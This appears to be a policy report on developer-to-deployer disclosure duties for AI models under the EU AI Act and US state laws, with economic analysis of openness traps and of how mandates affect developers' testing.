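The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a regulation dated July 8, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (Mondaq, 2026) explains which new date applies to which products, and Gardhouse and colleagues confirm the dates. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it should follow the same timetable.

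| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Article 53, for newly released models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Article 53, for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

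Some older models will be shut down before the extended deadline for documenting them. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, more than six months before that deadline.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking Article 53 or for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 89 lets a downstream provider complain to the AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

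*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on November 24 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Those questions do not show how strictly the Commission will enforce the duty to inform downstream providers.

Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms. These would help small companies most, since such companies have little power to negotiate with a frontier developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Office had not published any terms as of November. The Commission also plans guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

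The missing terms are easy to confuse with a set of EU contract clauses that already exists. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes these clauses, which are templates from March 2025 for public bodies that buy AI systems. They cover a buyer's contract with the supplier of a finished system, not that supplier's contract with a model developer. The European Commission (2025) created them as a working document and states that they do not represent its official position.

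### A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model

Punzi and colleagues worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine what these rules mean for a company that makes a recruitment tool. The tool uses another company's model, without training it further, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

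Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the tool's maker must show that the whole system complies. Punzi and colleagues broke the relevant rules down into 94 requirements and 488 questions. For some of the issues they raise, the table compares what Annex XII provides with what the maker could find out by itself.

| What the maker needs to know | From Annex XII | From its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Whether scores differ between groups of applicants | Nothing direct | Test invented applicants from different groups |
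| Which details in a CV affect the score | Nothing | Remove details and compare the scores |
| What data the developer used | Type, origin and methods of curation | Very little |
| Why the developer trained the model as it did | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whether an update has changed the scores | Nothing direct | Repeat its tests after the update |

Punzi and colleagues trace the shortage of information to the difference between two annexes. Annex XI sets out the documentation that developers prepare for the authorities, including details of the training process and the reasons for important design choices. Annex XII covers only part of this for the companies that build on their models, so a company that has to prove its product complies receives less information than the authorities that may check it. Punzi and colleagues argue that access to the fuller documentation would help these companies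 comply, and that the Code of Practice leaves most of the difference in place.

The lack of information also affects the employer, who depends on the maker's instructions to supervise the tool, and rejected applicants, who may have a right to an explanation of the decision. If the maker does not know why the model gave an applicant a low score, the employer will struggle to explain the score.

Annex XI would solve only part of the problem. A description of the training process would not show whether the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, which the maker can learn only by testing. The developer's bias tests, advance notice of updates and a stable version to test would be more useful. The maker could ask for these under the Code or try to put them in its Article 25(4) agreement.

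The maker's legal position is also stronger than Annex XII suggests, since the annex is only a minimum. If the maker cannot comply without a particular fact about the model, it can argue that the developer has failed the first test in Article 53. But it would have to show that it needs the fact, and the developer could reply that it is a trade secret. Punzi and colleagues analysed the rules, not the documents developers sent to customers, so their paper does not show how often makers lack information they need.

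### US state laws

US state laws differ in who receives the information.

| Law | Main recipients | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state's emergency office | Safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and a state regulator | Safety frameworks; incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent auditors | Evidence about a developer's safety practices |
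| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Organisations that use automated decision tools | Intended uses, limitations, risks and instructions |

Since January 2026, California's law has required developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use when they release it. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that kills more than 50 people. Deployers can read these reports, but a model that sometimes gets a child's medicine dose wrong would not normally count as a catastrophic risk.

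New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. An auditor like the one in Illinois can examine material that a developer would not publish, but deployers benefit only if they can see the auditor's conclusions.

Colorado's law is the only one of the four that requires information to pass directly from a developer to a deployer. It replaced a broader act from 2024 that never took effect. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026), it covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and healthcare. Developers must give deployers documentation on:

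- intended uses;
- categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and meaningful human review.

Developers must also tell deployers about material updates. This list is more useful than Annex XII for judging whether a tool is safe to use, because it includes known limitations and risks.

However, the law may not apply to the developer of the underlying model. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the law excludes general-purpose language models if their developer does not configure or market them for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. In the recruitment example, the tool's maker would then be the "developer" under Colorado law and the employer would be the "deployer". The maker would have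 to describe its tool's limitations to the employer but would have no matching right to information about the model. A model developer whose policy allowed recruitment with human review would not qualify for the exclusion, so it might have duties of its own.

Colorado can fine a company up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a deployer cannot sue under it for missing documentation. The law also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to another company, so a developer cannot use an indemnity to pass that risk to its customer.

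On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1, 2027, as the law's effective date. The detailed rules were less settled. The attorney general's office issued an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In comments for that hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

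### Capability forecasts

None of these laws requires a developer to give deployers capability forecasts. Article 53 covers a model that a company intends to build on, and Annex XII requires the model's release date but not its planned retirement date or details of its successor. Colorado's update notices cover a tool the deployer already uses.

The EU rules require developers to give some information about future models to the Commission rather than deployers. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing power threshold for systemic risk. The Code's safety and security chapter also asks signatories to estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest level of systemic risk their existing models have reached. Signatories give this estimate to the AI Office as part of their safety framework.

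## What disclosure mandates do to prices, openness and testing

A developer that has to disclose information still decides what to charge, how easy its model is to adapt and which tests to run. A disclosure law can therefore lead to more disclosure and still leave deployers or the public worse off.

### The case for a mandate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of what developers know about their models' safety problems and internal test results remains undisclosed. In the example with quality from 0 to 100, when half of developers have not run a test, deployers pay 41.4 to every developer that discloses nothing. If the law required developers to publish any results they had, deployers would pay the true value of a bad model that had been tested and 50 for an untested one.

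Enforcing a disclosure mandate requires finding out what a developer knows. Polinsky and Shavell point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that a government has powers that private parties lack, such as compelling people to testify under oath.

A mandate can also set a common format. A deployer cannot compare two models if one developer reports accuracy in English and the other reports average accuracy across 20 languages. Small deployers would benefit most, because they cannot negotiate for the information that a large bank might get. But a longer form is not necessarily more useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives the example of US federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending.

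### How an openness rule can raise prices

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a paper they revised in November 2026, examine how a developer changes its prices when a law makes it more open. By openness they mean the information, tools and rights that make a model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights. Their model has two periods:

1. An established developer, the incumbent, chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to make its model. A deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting the model. Better adaptation attracts more use, which teaches the deployer how to adapt this developer's models more cheaply.
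2. A second developer, the entrant, offers a rival model at the low fee. The deployer chooses between the two models and adapts the one it picks.

The incumbent's openness makes adaptation cheaper in the first period but also helps the deployer switch in the second, because published tools and configurations can work with the entrant's model too. The deployer's experience discourages switching, because it helps only with the incumbent's model.

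In the version with the simplest costs, an amount of adaptation Q costs the deployer Q²/(1 + openness) in the first period. In the second, both developers charge the low fee and are fully open, so the deployer compares what it has learned with what the incumbent published earlier. It stays with the incumbent if

k × (first-period adaptation) ≥ (first-period openness),

where k is the strength of its learning. The incumbent has three strategies to choose from:

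- **Harvest:** It charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the deployer leave later.
- **Defend:** It charges the high fee but restricts openness, so that switching remains unattractive.
- **Dominate:** It charges the low fee to encourage use. The deployer gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is more open than under Defend.

In the paper's main illustration, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. As learning becomes stronger, the incumbent moves from Harvest to Defend and then to Dominate, so openness falls and then rises. The table applies the paper's formulas to four values of k. Welfare here means the profits of both developers and the deployer plus the gains of the product's users, but excludes harm to outsiders.

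| k | Strategy without a rule | Fee | Openness | First-period adaptation | Welfare without a rule | Welfare with full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.69 | 57.9 | 154.2 |
| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.89 | 133.8 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

A rule that requires full openness makes the entrant's model so easy to adapt that the deployer will switch to it no matter what the incumbent does. The incumbent then has no reason to build loyalty with a low fee, so it charges 2.5. A Harvest developer was already doing this, so nothing changes. A Defend developer was already charging the high fee, so the deployer gets a more open model at the same price.

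The rule can do harm when the incumbent would otherwise choose Dominate. When k is 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period adaptation falls from 5.42 to 3.13 even though the model is more open. Second-period adaptation rises only from 13.55 to 14.06. The deployer's total profit falls from 42.7 to 35.5. The incumbent and the users also lose, and only the entrant gains. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

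In this example, the trap arises for only a small range of k. According to the paper's formulas, welfare falls only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range that Xu and colleagues study. At k = 0.24, the rule also raises the fee, but the benefit of easier switching outweighs the harm from the higher fee. In a similar example, adding a running cost of 0.25 per unit of use turned the loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

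The trap can also vanish if the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model. Suppose the clinic company has learned to write good test cases for children's doses and can use them with any model. The incumbent cannot rely on this experience to keep its customer, so it has less reason to charge a low fee. The rule then has no low fee to remove. The deployer also spends less on adapting the new model if it does switch. In the main illustration, welfare no longer falls once the learning coefficient for the rival's model exceeds about 0.005, which is small compared with about 0.26 for the incumbent's own model.

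Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are about equally capable, that the incumbent can choose only between two fees, that the deployer plans one period at a time, and that the entrant will enter the market. If entry is costly, an incumbent may limit its openness to keep the entrant out. In one of their examples, a mandate that ends this exclusion raises welfare.

### Technical resources and risk warnings

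The openness trap depends on information that makes a rival's model easier to adapt. A private warning that a model confuses adult and child doses does not do that. It might persuade the clinic company to switch, but only because the company learned that the model was unsuitable. A law requiring such warnings would therefore not give the developer this reason to raise its fee.

The effect of disclosure also depends on who receives the information. Xu and colleagues note that giving a regulator confidential access may help an entrant less than publication would, although they do not claim that confidentiality avoids the trap. Telling only the deployer may not avoid it, because the deployer is the company that would adapt the rival's model. A confidential guide to building evaluation software could help the deployer switch much more than a confidential list of one model's failures would.

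Before requiring developers to publish reusable technical resources, lawmakers should consider how the requirement might affect fees and how much of deployers' experience applies to only one model. For mandatory risk warnings, the greater concern is that developers will look for fewer risks.

### Why a developer might stop looking

A developer that must publish every result can avoid publishing a bad one by not running the test. Polinsky and Shavell show that a disclosure mandate can therefore reduce what companies know about their own products.

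In one of their examples, scaled up and applied to AI, a developer has 100 potential customers. Ninety would gain 5 each from its model and ten would gain 7 each, before subtracting any harm the model does them. There is a 25% chance that the harm is 4 per customer and a 75% chance that it is 6, so the average is 5.5. The developer can run a test to find out which. The test costs 20 for half of all developers and 100 for the other half.

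Suppose first that disclosure is mandatory. A developer that has not tested can sell only to the ten customers who gain 7. They will pay 1.5 each, so it earns 15. If it tests and finds the lower harm, it can charge 1 and sell to all 100 customers, earning 100. If it finds the higher harm, it can sell only to the ten, at 1 each, and earns 10. Its average income with a test is

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 10 = 32.5.

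The test adds 17.5 to its income but costs at least 20, so no developer runs it.

If disclosure is voluntary, a developer with a bad result can stay silent, and customers cannot tell it from one that has not tested. They expect a silent developer's model to do 5.71 of harm on average, so the ten customers pay about 1.29 each and the developer earns 12.9. Testing becomes more attractive because a developer with a bad result now earns 12.9 instead of 10, and one that does not test earns 12.9 instead of 15. The test is worth 21.8, so developers that can run it for 20 do so.

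| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What a test adds to income | 17.5 | 21.8 |
| Developers that test | None | Those with a cost of 20 |
| Average welfare | 15 | 16.25 |

Voluntary disclosure does slightly better here because some developers discover that their models are safer than customers had feared. If the chance of the lower harm is 80%, a mandate does better, with average welfare of 79 compared with 70 under voluntary disclosure. The rule then doesn't affect which developers test, but under voluntary disclosure those with bad results stay silent and sell to people who lose by buying. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition for when each rule is better.

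The model assumes that all the harm falls on customers. If others are harmed too, these figures can understate the damage from both hiding a bad test result and failing to test.

The two disclosure rules have the same effect if a company has to pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, because customers then don't need to know the risk. The company still has a reason to test, because it can use the result to estimate its liability and set its price. If customers can take precautions, it also has a reason to tell them bad news. If the company is liable only for carelessness, the mandate can still discourage testing. Developers are far from fully liable to deployers, since their standard contracts cap damages and exclude most lost profits.

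Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting a risk. This could make companies more willing to test, because a bad result would harm them less. However, a safe harbour that also protected a company from paying for harm would weaken another reason to test. A narrower rule could waive penalties for companies that report promptly but leave injured people's claims intact.

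### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure mandate would cause no loss of knowledge if the government could also regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that it can. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. A regulator would find it even harder to list the right tests for a model that thousands of companies use for different purposes.

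Regulators also may not know what a test costs, which affects whether requiring it is worthwhile. In a version of the reliability example where the model has a 0.6 probability of being reliable, the deployer will use it untested, so the developer earns 30. If the developer had to test the model and publish the result, it would earn only 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so it would avoid even a free test. Without the test, outsiders expect to lose 32 and welfare is 18.

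If the developer has a duty to test, the deployer uses the model only if it is reliable, and welfare rises to 78 minus the cost of the test. But if the test costs 25 and the developer has only this customer, the developer expects to lose 7 by offering the model. If it withdraws the model, welfare falls to 0. The deployer would pay to keep the model available, because the test raises its expected gain from 20 to 60. A developer with ten similar customers could spread the cost of one test among them. A duty to test is therefore hardest on developers that have few customers or whose tests each apply to only one deployer's product.

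The duty could instead specify what a company must be able to report. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose "error profiles", which show how a system's errors are distributed across types of decision and groups of people. The maker of a recruitment tool, for instance, would have to measure and report how often it wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men. If the disparities were large, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify them.

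Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can disclose error rates without revealing trade secrets, and that regulators should not accept claims of secrecy without scrutiny. Error rates would also do little to help a deployer adapt a rival's model, so requiring their disclosure should not cause an openness trap. Measuring them would still cost money, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which groups or decisions matter in a customer's product. The regulator could require the developer to test the model's general behaviour and the deployer to test the finished product.

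### Evidence from existing mandates

The best evidence comes from products simpler than AI models. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on several disclosure schemes. Hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and shifted customers towards restaurants with better grades. Mandatory nutrition labels also changed what people bought. When labelling was voluntary, makers of less healthy foods often disclosed nothing.

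Healthcare report cards changed patients' choices and doctors' behaviour, but also led some providers to select patients who would improve their results. An AI developer could similarly improve its results by choosing easy test questions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* warns that developers could respond to rules about training data by relabelling or cherry-picking datasets instead of using less sensitive data. It adds that customers can pressure developers only if they have a better alternative.

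Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on AI. Participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided many of the poor systems and did better, though the benefit shrank when most systems were poor. In a separate condition with many poor systems, participants who saw both measures avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had always delegated. The participants were individuals making small decisions, so companies with engineers and their own tests might use the information better.

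The evidence on how mandates affect developers' fees and testing is still mostly theoretical. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Polinsky and Shavell estimated their economic models from companies' behaviour, and the EU could not fine developers for breaking its disclosure duty until August 2026. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test one part of their theory. Researchers would give teams different amounts of experience with one developer's model, then ask them to adapt either that model or a rival's to the same standard. They would compare the costs to measure how much of the experience carries over to the rival's model.
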